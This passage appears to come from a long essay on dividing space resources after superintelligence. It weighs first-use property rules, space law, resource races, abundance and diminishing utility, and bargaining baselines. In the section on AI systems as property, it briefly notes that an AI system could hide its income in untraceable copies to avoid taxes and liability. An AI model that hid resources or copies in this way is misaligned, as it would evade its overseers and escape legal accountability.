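The test's weak point is its condition about waivers. A defender of property could accept the rest of the test but let Ana acquire only a fixed package of rights, so that she could not keep the harmful ones and drop those that help others. Many more claims would then succeed. A claim to a galaxy that only Ana's probes could ever reach might also pass, since Ben would not have reached it in a world without her. An enforcer who accepted Spafford's conclusion would still have to divide resources. For resources that nobody owns, Spafford endorses luck egalitarianism, roughly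 the view that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck. An enforcer applying it would have to decide how much of an asteroid each person may use.

### What counts as using an asteroid

Suppose Ana's probe reaches an asteroid in year 10 and leaves a radio beacon there. Ben's probe arrives in year 12 and opens a mine. By year 20 the mine has used 1 percent of the rock, and Ana and Ben both say they were first.

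| What starts a claim | How far it reaches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival or a beacon | The whole asteroid | Ana owns all of it |
| Arrival or a beacon | The landing site | Ana owns the site, and Ben may mine elsewhere |
| A working mine | The whole asteroid | Ben owns all of it |
| A working mine | The rock in use | Ben owns 1 percent, and the rest is unowned |

Locke's text supports more than one of these answers. His rule for land favours the last row, since a farmer owns only as much as he can cultivate and use. But Locke also thought that a hunter has a claim to a hare while still chasing it. By that reasoning, Ana's claim could begin when her probe leaves Earth.

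If placing a beacon were enough to claim an asteroid, one company could cheaply mark every asteroid before anyone had mined one. Requiring a mine prevents this but gives people a reason to dig up things they don't need yet. It also stops anyone from claiming an asteroid in order to keep it as it is. An astronomer who studies an untouched surface from a distance is using it in some sense, and Nozick raised a similar question about wild land that ecologists survey from aircraft. Locke called uncultivated land "waste", and his favourite example was America, where people already lived.

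Property law has other ways to decide how far a claim reaches. In many legal systems, for instance, the owner of the surface also owns the minerals below it. Such rules are hard to apply to a star system, which has no obvious surface, or to a galaxy, which has no obvious edge.

Large claims also make it harder to establish who was first. If two probes land on opposite sides of a galaxy within a few years of each other, there may be no fact about which landed first. Under special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of two events if light could not have travelled from one to the other in the time between them. An enforcer could choose an official clock, but that choice would sometimes decide who gets the galaxy. The problem doesn't arise if each claim covers only the place where the probe landed.

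### The law today

Under international law, countries can't gain territory in space by being the first to use it. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, bars them from appropriating the Moon and other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The article doesn't mention companies, but the treaty makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space.

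The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 allows American citizens and companies to own and sell resources they extract in space, but states that the country is not claiming any celestial body. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have also passed laws to support space mining, according to *Space governance*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have set stricter rules for natural resources, but the main space powers never joined it.

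The United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords in 2020, and more than 40 countries have now joined. Under the accords, which are not legally binding, extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The accords also provide for temporary safety zones around a country's operations, and others are expected to coordinate with that country before approaching. Safety zones do not grant ownership, but a long-lasting one around the best ice on the Moon could have much the same effect.

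Under the American approach, a company can own the ore it mines from an asteroid but not the asteroid itself. Locke similarly wrote that the ocean remains common although each fish belongs to whoever catches it. The distinction matters less as mining improves, because a company that can extract an entire asteroid can own all of it by doing so.

Locke also held that nobody may enclose an English village common without the consent of the other commoners, because the law of the land has deliberately left it common. If the Outer Space Treaty is a similar agreement to leave asteroids common, his theory forbids people to take them without permission. But the treaty may be too vague to have this effect. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that nobody is sure which private uses of space resources would violate it.

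### Races and permanent leads

If the first user becomes the owner, people have a reason to hurry even when waiting would be better for everyone. Suppose two companies race for an asteroid worth 100 credits. Each has an even chance of winning, so each might spend up to 50 credits to get there faster. Together they could spend the asteroid's entire value before anyone mines it.

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the legal scholar Frank Fagan (2026) thinks a race can be worthwhile if the benefit of bringing something under an owner's control is greater than what the racers spend. He notes that a racer who knows its rival is faster may drop out early, which limits the waste. But companies with equally good AI would have little reason to drop out.

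In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled how such a race might unfold between the stars. Colonists settle a star system, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other systems. They can vary how long they stay, how many seeds they launch and how fast the seeds travel. Whatever most colonists want, the frontier comes to consist of the descendants of those whose choices kept them in front, because slower colonists reach systems that are already taken. This selection favours burning resources to stay ahead over saving them. An enforcer that recognised claims only on arrival would not remove the pressure to race, since nobody could reserve a system and then travel there slowly.

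Forethought is more worried about who ends up dominant than about waste. The Sun gives off roughly a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could claim much of that energy, outgrow all its rivals without fighting them, and hold more resources than they do permanently.

A head start of a few years might be enough for one company to claim most of the asteroids. Suppose two companies start with the same amount of mining equipment and double it every year, but one begins three years earlier. The early company will have eight times as much equipment as the other for as long as both keep doubling. If each claims asteroids in proportion to its equipment, the early company will own eight-ninths of them once all of them are claimed. From then on, the enforcer will stop the other company from taking any of that share.

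Locke's limits would not prevent this. He thought that no single person's labour could subdue more than a small part of the earth, and that if people took too much, the excess would rot. Machines remove the first limit, and metal and starlight turned into computing do not rot. He also counted turf cut by a man's servant as the man's own. By the same reasoning, whoever launched a self-copying probe could claim everything its copies built.

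### AI systems as finders and as prizes

Fagan reaches a similar conclusion through a legal doctrine called accession, which assigns a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to, as when the owner of a cow owns its calf. He argues that if a company's AI system creates another system without instructions, the company should own the new system and what it earns, because otherwise the company would have less reason to build the first one. He would apply this even to a system created a century later, if the company still existed and people could trace the connection.

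He would apply the rule of first possession to AI systems that nobody can trace to an owner. If such a system runs on servers that only one company uses, that company should get it. If it runs in the cloud, it should belong to the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody of it, much as a wild elk belongs to the hunter who catches it. For systems that cost more to capture than they are worth, he suggests that governments or charities pay bounties.

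In Fagan's scheme, AI systems are property that people acquire. He rejects letting AI systems own property because a system could hide its income in untraceable copies and avoid taxes and liability. An enforcer able to monitor all computation would largely remove this worry. If the enforcer treated an AI system as a claimant, capturing the system would be a boundary violation. By Locke's reasoning, a digital mind that owned itself would also own an asteroid it was the first to mine.

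### Limiting claims

Supporters of first use can answer much of the objection about speed by limiting what a claim covers. The Oklahoma land run of 1889 is a rough precedent. Settlers waited at the border for a signal and then raced for plots, but nobody could claim more than 160 acres. Some people slipped in early to take the best land, which a superintelligent enforcer could have prevented. The government had obtained the land from Native American nations, so it was not unowned in the way an asteroid is.

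A limit on the size of claims reduces the reward for speed, but it also moves the rule toward equal division. If each person may claim only one plot and there are enough plots for everyone, being first determines which plot a person gets but hardly affects how much, so the shares are close to equal. A looser limit preserves more of the reward for pioneers and more of the inequality.

Nozick's discussion of discoveries suggests limiting the duration of claims instead. He imagines someone who finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. Other people lose nothing at first, because they would not have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, so he proposes that the finder's rights might be limited, for example by restricting what can be left to heirs. If Ana reaches an asteroid ten years before anyone else could have, she has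 a good case for ten years of exclusive use and a much weaker one for owning it forever. A ten-year claim would still reward her for arriving early. However, short claims could discourage projects that take centuries to produce benefits, and the enforcer would have to estimate when other people would have arrived.

Forethought suggests delaying the race for resources in space. Countries could ban certain types or quantities of claims, or require approval from several governments before anyone uses those resources. The restrictions could take effect only once the space economy reached 1 percent the size of Earth's, so they would not burden small projects today. New treaties could also make travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement. A delay would disadvantage people who could have used the resources sooner, but it would give others time to catch up.

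First-come rules have often given way as the stakes rose. Fagan's examples are street parking, which many towns now reserve for residents where space is short, and internet domain names, which originally went to whoever registered them first. Speculators bought names matching famous trademarks and offered them to the trademark owners at high prices, until American courts and Congress sided with the owners. In both cases, an existing authority could change the rule after people had begun to exploit it. 80,000 Hours points out that self-copying probes might settle most reachable places in a rush that would be hard to reverse. A rule for space would therefore probably have to be in place before the probes launch.

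80,000 Hours also gives a reason why governments might agree on one. Any given country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive into the distant future, so it should care less about resources that will matter only then, and might give them up to show goodwill. The profile concedes that experience does not clearly support this. A government would also find it much harder to give up these resources once its own probes were ready to launch.

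## The argument that abundance makes the division matter less

A fourth position is that who gets what matters much less once there is enough, whereas supporters of equal shares, existing holdings and first use all assume that it matters a great deal. If a superintelligence can turn the Solar System into power stations, machines and compute, a tiny share might give a person nearly everything they want, and people would have far less reason to fight over the rest.

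### How much there is

In a 2024 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman estimated that humanity now uses about 10^13 watts. He put the sunlight reaching the top of Earth's atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts, and the Sun's total output at about 2 billion times that.

| Source | Total watts | Watts per person, for 8 billion people |
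|---|---|---|
| Present human use | 10^13 | 1,250 |
| 5 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth | 10^16 | 1.25 million |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^16 |

A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a body on about 100. If machines become as efficient as biology, a million watts could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains or 10,000 human-sized robots. The artificial minds would work all 8,760 hours of the year, and the same amount of human labour would cost about $44 billion at $100 an hour. Shulman, thinking of wages at the high end of today's range, puts the figure above $50 billion a year for every person on Earth.

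Those dollar figures can't be read as incomes, because skilled work costs $100 an hour only while it is scarce. It would be very cheap if everyone had 50,000 skilled workers. The energy figures are more reliable, though they depend on people building the collectors and on computers becoming far more efficient. They are also averages for a population of today's size. If one company owned every collector, the average would be the same, but everyone else could be poor. Digital minds that copied themselves freely could also use up any surplus.

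### What a small share could buy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider how such growth should change policy, whatever a person's politics. They conclude, among other things, that everyone alive during the transition to superintelligence should get some of the benefit. They give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If the technology could kill everyone, she shares the risk without having agreed to it, so fairness requires that she also gain if things go well.

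They also point out that generosity would become cheap. Suppose the world economy grew until 5 percent of it could give everyone $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and entertainment. For a population of 7.6 billion, this would take an economy of about $6 quadrillion, or 50 to 75 times the 2017 economy, depending on how one measures it. That is about six doublings, which would take two centuries if output per person kept doubling roughly every 35 years, as it has over the past century. Bostrom and his co-authors expect advanced AI to shorten this considerably.

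At larger scales, providing for everyone would take a tiny share of the available resources. Giving each of 8 billion people a million watts, about 800 times what the average person uses now, would take one part in 50 billion of the Sun's output.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a very rich world, whether there is any generosity matters more than how much. A poor state that gives 0.1 percent of its income to foreigners helps them little more than one that gives nothing. An extremely rich state could give everyone on Earth an excellent life with the same 0.1 percent, and raising the figure to 10 percent might add little. They call this guaranteed minimum "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. It would also cover many aims besides human welfare that need few resources, including the protection of animals, as long as hardly anyone opposes them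 for reasons other than the resources they use.

Present-day giving provides some support for this argument. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of those earnings. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that great wealth does not make people much more generous. But 6 percent of the Solar System's output would cover the minimum millions of times over, provided some of it went to people with nothing.

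Abundance would make this minimum very cheap, but the designers of a boundary-enforcing regime would still have to include it in the initial division, as they would any payment that owners might refuse to make.

### Everything or nothing on a coin flip

More fundamentally, abundance might matter because most people benefit less from each additional unit of resources. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that a person choosing between gambles picks the one with the highest average utility. If utility is logarithmic, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility, so going from one house to two is as good as going from a thousand to two thousand.

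Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for resources equal to a billion (10^9) times what one person needs to subsist. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting everything, and the loser gets bare subsistence. Someone offers Ben 0.1 percent of the total instead, which is a million times subsistence. If his utility is the natural logarithm of his resources, with subsistence counting as 1, then:

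- The certain 0.1 percent gives him ln 10^6 = 13.8.
- The coin flip gives him 0.5 × ln 10^9 + 0.5 × ln 1 = 10.4.

Ben takes the 0.1 percent. He would need a two-in-three chance of winning for the fight to be equally good, and he would accept as little as 0.003 percent of the total to avoid the coin flip. If the loser got nothing, Ben's logarithmic utility from losing would fall without limit, and he would accept almost any offer above zero.

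Now suppose Ben's utility is linear, meaning twice the resources are always twice as good. The 0.1 percent gives him 1 million and the coin flip gives him 500 million on average, so he fights, and he will turn down any offer of less than half.

Much of the case for abundance depends on whether people's values are satiable, gaining less and less from further resources, or linear, gaining in proportion to them. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought argues that having 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than having an 80 percent chance of all of it. This is clearly true for a country with satiable values, but a country with linear values would be indifferent between the two, leaving aside any losses from competing for the whole pie.

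Because fighting destroys resources, even linear competitors have a reason to settle. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that agents with different values who are competing for power may all expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. If Ana and Ben both have linear values and fighting would destroy a tenth of the resources, each can expect 45 percent from a fight and 50 percent from an equal split. But neither would settle for much less than 45 percent, so this reason to settle doesn't support the idea that a tiny share is enough.

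Uncertainty about who will win is also a reason to share. Bostrom and colleagues note that nobody yet knows who will build advanced AI, or when and where. People with satiable values would therefore gain from agreeing in advance that whoever wins will share, as a form of insurance. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is probably true of power, since most people would much rather control their own life for certain than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling nobody's. This reason to share weakens as it becomes clearer who is likely to win.

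### Trading nearby stars for distant ones

Someone with satiable values and someone with linear values can both do better than an even split, because they want different things. Suppose there are 1,000 nearby stars, which people can use soon, and a million distant ones that nobody can use for a very long time. Ben wants to live among nearby stars and has no use for any he will never see. Ana wants as many stars as possible and does not mind where they are or how long she has to wait. Ben offers Ana his half of the distant stars for her half of the nearby ones.

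| Ben's initial share | Ben's nearby stars before trade | Ben's nearby stars after trade | Ana's stars before trade | Ana's stars after trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 500 | 1,000 | 500,500 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | 10 | 1,000 | 990,990 | 1,000,000 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,001,000 | 1,001,000 |

Ben gets every nearby star whether he starts with half of everything or a hundredth of it. Ana gains too, because she gives up at most 990 stars and receives at least 10,000. Ben needs an initial share of only about 0.1 percent for Ana to gain from the trade, though with no share he has nothing to offer. Above that minimum, the initial division hardly matters here, whereas it made Ben up to ten times richer or poorer when he and Ana had only sunlight to trade for credits.

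The example gives Ben favourable terms, since Ana is the only seller and could demand all his distant stars in return for only a few nearby ones. If many owners shared her values, they would compete to trade with him and he would get a better price.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord extends the idea of trade to people with different moral views, who can make exchanges that both sides think make the world better. Forethought imagines one group that wants a pleasant, familiar utopia and another that wants as much happiness as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other reachable galaxies, each gets nearly the best future it could have hoped for.

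Forethought lists several differences that make such trades possible. People may want different kinds of resources, such as rocky planets or beautiful nebulae, or resources in different places. They may also differ in how patient they are, or in how willing they are to accept a risk, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Superintelligent negotiators could find many more of these trades than people do today and write unbreakable contracts.

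Trade can still go wrong. If a few people hold all the power, some values may have nobody to bargain for them, and a majority could ban something that a minority values highly. Forethought is particularly worried about threats. Suppose Ben cares deeply about animals and Ana does not care at all. Ana could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless he pays her. If she kept the animals on her own land and they were not claimants, she would cross no boundary, so an enforcer that looked only for violations would not stop her. Even if few people carried out such threats, the resulting suffering could destroy most of the future's value for anyone who gives suffering more weight than happiness.

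### When everyone wants more

Trade helps much less when both sides have linear values. If Ana and Ben each own a galaxy, trade can at best make both galaxies nearly perfect by Ana's standards while also satisfying Ben. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that this would only double what she had. To gain a hundredfold this way, she would need something nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems at once.

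Larger gains are possible if people also share some aims. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations, so each, deciding alone, makes simulations. If they all agreed to build civilisations, each would get a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, and so would be a thousand times better off by their own standards.

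In a second example, 10 billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10^−12)g

where x is what they spend on basics for themselves, y is what they spend on their own simulations, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

| Who owns the money | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
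| Everyone equally, deciding separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Everyone equally, deciding together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

These people are both satiable and linear. Each wants at most $400 worth of basics before turning to simulations, and every dollar after that adds the same amount of value. Who owns the money determines what happens to nearly all of it, even though someone who surveyed their everyday needs would conclude that they would soon have enough.

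Forethought warns that the result depends on the formula. People today often spend fixed fractions of their budget on different things regardless of price, and people with such preferences would not spend more on the shared good if it became effectively cheaper. Free riding is also a problem, because each person would prefer that everyone else pay. Governments usually solve this with taxes, which the initial division would again have to allow.

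### Evidence that wants level off

The elasticity of marginal utility measures how quickly extra income loses value as income rises. If it is 0, every dollar is worth the same. If it is 1, the logarithmic case, an additional dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), by Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, estimated the elasticity from six large surveys of happiness covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26.

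Ben's decision about the coin flip depends heavily on the exact value. The next table sets the utility of subsistence at 0. Numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Elasticity | Certain 0.1 percent | Coin flip for everything | Ben prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 million | 500 million | The coin flip |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 32,000 | The coin flip |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 13.8 | 10.4 | The certain share |
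| 1.26 | 3.74 | 1.91 | The certain share |

At an elasticity of 1.26, owning 0.1 percent of everything is nearly 98 percent as good as owning all of it. At 0.5, Ben's returns still diminish, but he gambles anyway, and he stops only at about 0.93. The argument from abundance therefore works only if returns diminish about as fast as they do under logarithmic utility, or faster.

Research on income and mood fits the logarithm reasonably well. According to *The Money Buffer Effect in China*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton found that people with above-average incomes rated their lives more highly but hardly felt any better from day to day. Matthew Killingsworth, another psychologist, later found no such plateau in daily mood. To resolve the disagreement, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers (2023) reanalysed Killingsworth's data, which came from 33,391 employed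 American adults who reported how they felt when their phones prompted them.

*Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions* (Rohrer and Wenz, 2024) describes how Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers divided people by how happy they were compared with others on similar incomes, then estimated separate slopes for happiness against income below and above $100,000 a year. Up to $100,000, happiness rose with the logarithm of income at every level of happiness they examined. Above it, happiness stopped rising significantly among the least happy people but continued to rise among the rest.

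On these figures, money does keep buying happiness, as news reports often said, but at a rapidly falling rate. If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, going from $100,000 to $200,000 adds only as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000, although it takes twice as much money. *Fairness, Trust, and Well-Being Among Young Adults* describes a ten-year study of 4,942 American adults by Ed Diener and colleagues, which also found that well-being rose with income but more slowly at higher incomes.

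Rohrer and Wenz object to reading the 2023 result as the effect of money, because the study compares different people at different incomes, and richer people may be happier for other reasons, such as better health. Killingsworth and his co-authors also write as if there were one unhappy group whose suffering stops falling at $100,000. That follows only if people keep roughly the same place in the happiness ranking as their incomes change, but someone among the least happy at $50,000 might be in the middle at $150,000.

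Even a perfect study of present incomes would be weak evidence of how much people would value galaxies. Surveys of this kind cover incomes from perhaps $10,000 to a little over $500,000, which is fewer than six doublings, while Ben's choice involves 30. Reported happiness also has to level off eventually because the scale has a highest possible answer, whether or not people's wants level off. And nobody in these surveys could buy an extra century of life or a thousand copies of themselves, so their answers cannot show how much they would value those things.

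The evidence suggests that most people would benefit greatly from a modest share of what a superintelligence could produce, and much less from a second share of the same size. It does not show that the benefit of extra resources would keep falling as quickly through another 24 doublings, when people could buy things that do not exist today.

### Longer lives

The hundredth room in a mansion adds almost nothing, but someone who enjoys living may value their second million years as much as their first. A digital mind needs energy for every moment it runs, so its maximum lifespan is roughly its stock of energy divided by its rate of use. Someone who owns a thousand galaxies could therefore live about a thousand times as long as someone who owns one.

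If this is right, dividing space unequally means some people die much sooner than others. Suppose 20 people take 99 percent of the reachable universe and share none of it. Everyone else might live for 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. A person who runs out of energy after 100 billion years dies because of how the stars were divided, even though both lifespans sound like forever. Critics of unequal division compare this to letting the poor freeze because the rich have taken all the firewood.

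One answer is that energy is abundant. The Sun gives off enough in one second to run a 20-watt mind for about 600 quadrillion years. If people could store that energy without loss and divided it equally among 8 billion minds, each could live for about 80 million years. So even a very unequal division could leave everyone with an extremely long life, and the dispute would be about what happens after that.

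People may also value distant years less than near ones. Given a choice between a certain million years of good life and a coin flip between a billion years and dying at 80, anyone who valued every year equally would take the coin flip, since it offers 500 million years on average. Many people would probably take the million, though nobody has tested this on people who could actually have either. If they did, lifespan would have diminishing returns for them too.

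Defenders of the lifespan argument can reply that someone who makes this choice at 40 is deciding for a person who will be a million years old and may very much want to go on living. This reply is serious, especially if nobody can change the division later. It also shows that how much the division matters depends heavily on whether people value their own future linearly. If most people do, or come to do so once ageing no longer kills them, they will all be competing for the same energy for the same purpose, and trade will help them little.

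### Filling the universe with good lives

Total utilitarians, who judge outcomes by their total well-being, have linear values for a different reason. They want as many good lives as possible, so a second galaxy full of happy people is worth as much as the first. Bostrom and colleagues cite estimates that the stars within reach could support around 10^35 human lives, or 10^58 or more digital ones. A share of 0.1 percent would still allow 10^32 human lives, but a total utilitarian would value the missing 99.9 percent about a thousand times as much as what remained.

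But total utilitarians have no particular reason to want equal shares, because they care about what owners do with resources. They would rather see one generous person own a thousand galaxies than a thousand people own one each and leave them empty. People who only want a comfortable home could sell them the distant galaxies cheaply. It should therefore be easy for people with satiable wants to be generous about space, and for total utilitarians to be generous about Earth.

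This works only while linear values are rare, and wealth may make them more common. Forethought argues that as people become millions of times richer and run out of ordinary things to buy, they will spend a growing share of their wealth on the things whose value to them falls most slowly as they get more. For some people this will be helping others. Others may want more copies of themselves, shrines to their own image, or galaxies to collect. Someone who happily sold a galaxy for a beach house in the first year might want the galaxy back a thousand years later.

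### Goods valued for rank

People also want some things because others have less of them. If Ana and Ben each want to own more galaxy-sized works of art than the other, no amount of growth can satisfy them both. Multiplying everyone's resources by a billion would leave their ranks unchanged.

Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, studied how much rank matters among 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. They reasoned that people mainly compare themselves with others in their own region, so if only relative income mattered, average well-being should be no higher in a rich county than in a poor one. They concluded that both absolute and relative income reduce negative emotions, but that only relative income increases positive ones. If this were true everywhere, abundance would spare people much misery but make them no more joyful. However, the study covers one country and ordinary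 incomes, so it is weak evidence of how very rich people would feel.

Inequality on a cosmic scale might hurt people less than its size suggests, since someone who compares herself with her neighbours may not care who owns the Andromeda galaxy. People can also compete for many kinds of status, so someone with modest landholdings can be the best violinist in her town. If a boundary-enforcing regime allowed people to leave their communities, they could join another where people didn't rank each other by wealth.

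People's desire to rank above others in ownership gives designers little help in choosing a division. If two people each insist on having more than the other, any division will disappoint at least one of them. Equal shares would disappoint both, though neither would rank below the other.

Abundance also doesn't help with things that exist only once, such as the valley where Ana and Ben grew up. Two religions that claim the same holy site may each refuse to give it up, even in exchange for a galaxy.

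## The baseline against which people are better off

Much of the appeal of abundance is that a rich enough future could leave everyone better off. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Whether a change qualifies depends on the baseline, meaning the situation people compare it with. Someone who gets 20 credits is better off compared with a baseline of 5 credits but worse off compared with a baseline of 30.

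Even with a fixed baseline, many outcomes can pass the test. Suppose Ana has 9 credits and Ben has 1. If they cooperate, perhaps by letting an enforcer keep the peace while machines mine the asteroids, they will have 1,000 credits between them.

| How they divide the 1,000 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben gets one extra credit | 998 | 2 |
| In proportion to what they had | 900 | 100 |
| Each gets half the gain | 504 | 496 |

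All three outcomes are Pareto improvements on 9 and 1. A regime that promised only to leave nobody worse off could keep that promise whether it doubled Ben's wealth or multiplied it by 496.

### The fallback, the surplus and the split

Nash's theory of bargaining, which Critch used in his account of boundaries, separates the disagreement point from the surplus. The disagreement point, or fallback, is what Ana and Ben each get if they don't cooperate, here 9 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the same idea in social contract theory the "no agreement position". The surplus, which Ana and Ben have to split, is the 990 that cooperation adds to their fallbacks.

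If an extra credit is always worth the same to both of them, halving the surplus maximises the product of their gains, as Nash's solution requires. The product is then 495 × 495, or about 245,000. Dividing in proportion to holdings gives 891 × 99, or about 88,000, and leaving Ben with 2 credits gives only 989. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, sets out the four conditions from which Nash derived his solution:

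- No other deal would make both people better off.
- Swapping the players' labels does not change the solution.
- Changing the units that measure utility does not change it either.
- Removing deals that the players would not have chosen makes no difference.

When both people value credits the same way, the first two conditions are enough to give each of them half. But the condition about labels assumes that the two should be treated alike. Without such conditions, more than one outcome is often possible in bargaining theory. For example, Ana and Ben might each name a share, with both getting nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Splits of 50–50, 70–30 and 80–20 are then all stable, because neither can gain by changing only their own demand.

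When Ana and Ben split the surplus evenly, she has 8 credits more than he does after the deal, just as she did before it. If they had started with 5 each, they would have ended with 500 each, so starting nine times as rich as Ben leaves Ana only 4 credits better off than an equal start would. This is the strongest version of the claim that abundance makes small initial differences fade, but it depends on an even split of the surplus. If they divide the 1,000 in proportion to what they had, Ana stays nine times as rich as Ben however large the total becomes.

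The split also depends on how much Ana needs Ben. Suppose she owns the machines and could make 900 credits alone, while he could make only 1. Together they still make 1,000, but now only 99 of that depends on their cooperation. Splitting this surplus equally gives her 949.5 and him 50.5.

Diminishing returns made Ben willing to accept a small certain share in the last section, and they also weaken his bargaining position here. If his satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his credits and Ana's rises in proportion to hers, Nash's solution gives him about 163 credits and her 837 when Ana starts with 9 and Ben with 1. Rasmusen's own model also gives a smaller share to the more risk-averse player.

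Impatience has a similar effect. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns making offers and the total shrinks after each refusal, so the more impatient person gets less. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might arrive in time to save some people alive today from ageing. An old woman bargaining over its benefits would have good reason to settle quickly, and the other side could use that to offer her less.

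### Four possible baselines

Suppose that without advanced AI, Ana would live off her property and end up with 15 credits, while Ben would work for wages and end up with 21. If they fought over the new wealth, Ana would win 800, Ben would get nothing, and the fighting would destroy the other 200. The table shows what Ana and Ben would receive if they equally split the surplus over each baseline.

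| Baseline | Fallbacks (Ana/Ben) | Result (Ana/Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 9 and 1 | 504 and 496 |
| A world without advanced AI | 15 and 21 | 497 and 503 |
| Equal division of what they have now | 5 and 5 | 500 and 500 |
| Open conflict | 800 and 0 | 900 and 100 |

Defenders of present holdings can say that people know what they own and have built their lives around it. In a 1975 chapter, available online as Econlib's *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the economist James Buchanan added the more practical reason that any proposal for change has to begin with the rights people have now, because no others exist. "We start from here," he wrote, but he denied that this was a defence of the status quo. He also counted membership in a political community, and the community's power to finance public services, as part of the status quo. If that membership gives Ben a vote on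 taxing Ana's new wealth, his fallback may be well above 1 credit.

A world without advanced AI is a natural baseline for people who think that AI developers are changing everyone's lives without asking. On this view, nobody should be made worse off by a change they never agreed to. This baseline protects Ben's wages as well as his property. With 2 credits he would be better off than he is now but far worse off than if he had kept his job. But applying the baseline requires estimating how history would have gone without AI, including whether there would have been a great war or a cure for cancer. It also sets a low minimum, since a developer who kept 978 credits and gave Ben 22 would have left him better off than he would have been without AI.

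Supporters of equal division argue that neither Ana nor Ben made the asteroids, so neither should start with a bargaining advantage. Unlike the other baselines, equal division does not describe what either person has, would have had or could take. If Ana could make 900 credits alone, she would turn down an equal split of the 1,000 unless she cared about fairness or someone forced her to accept it.

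The argument for a conflict baseline is that people will not keep an agreement if they expect to do better by fighting, so any agreement that ignores strength is fragile.

### Buchanan's natural distribution

Buchanan worked out this reasoning in the preceding chapter, Econlib's *Constitutional Contract*. He imagined two people sharing an island without law. Each divides their effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing the other's. They adjust to each other until neither can gain by changing their own behaviour. Buchanan called the result the "natural distribution", a term he took from the economist Winston Bush. Neither person has property rights yet, but both can predict roughly what they will end up with, so they can bargain from there.

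Guarding and stealing waste effort, so two people can both gain by agreeing to do less of both. In Buchanan's example, A gets 10 units and B gets 2 in anarchy, and a disarmament agreement raises their shares to 15 and 7. If A later comes to believe that a return to anarchy would give each of them 6, A might accept a new division of 13 and 9 to keep the peace.

Buchanan wanted to explain how rights could emerge among self-interested people without assuming that they were equals. In his theory, if B lives better by stealing than by farming, B will not agree to respect the harvest of A, the better producer, until A hands over some goods or land. Buchanan concluded that self-interested people will not necessarily agree to Locke's rule that each keeps what they produce, though he thought A and B might well settle on it if it left both better off than anarchy.

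But the same reasoning can lead to slavery. If A is strong enough to seize nearly everything B makes, B may agree to work for A in return for slightly more than bare subsistence. Both are better off than if they went on fighting, so the agreement is a Pareto improvement on the conflict baseline. Buchanan included the case to make his theory fully general, not to recommend slavery. The case is a strong reason not to consider an agreement fair just because it leaves both sides better off than open conflict would.

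Buchanan compared the state to a referee in a game of marbles, who only enforces the division of marbles that the two players have agreed on. An AI enforcer could play the same role, but it would remove one source of pressure on the strong. In Buchanan's account of a larger community, one person, A, gives up some of what the agreement promised because the state may become reluctant to defend rights that no longer match people's strength. If A could rely completely on the enforcer, A would not have this reason to give anything up.

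### Power without law

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, model an economy in which power alone determines who gets what. People are ordered by strength, and a stronger person can take whatever they want from a weaker one. This "jungle" is in equilibrium when nobody wants anything that a weaker person holds. Several standard results about competitive markets also hold there, so an orderly equilibrium is no evidence that the starting distribution of strength or property was fair. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, add that power can come from rank and persuasive speech as well as brute force.

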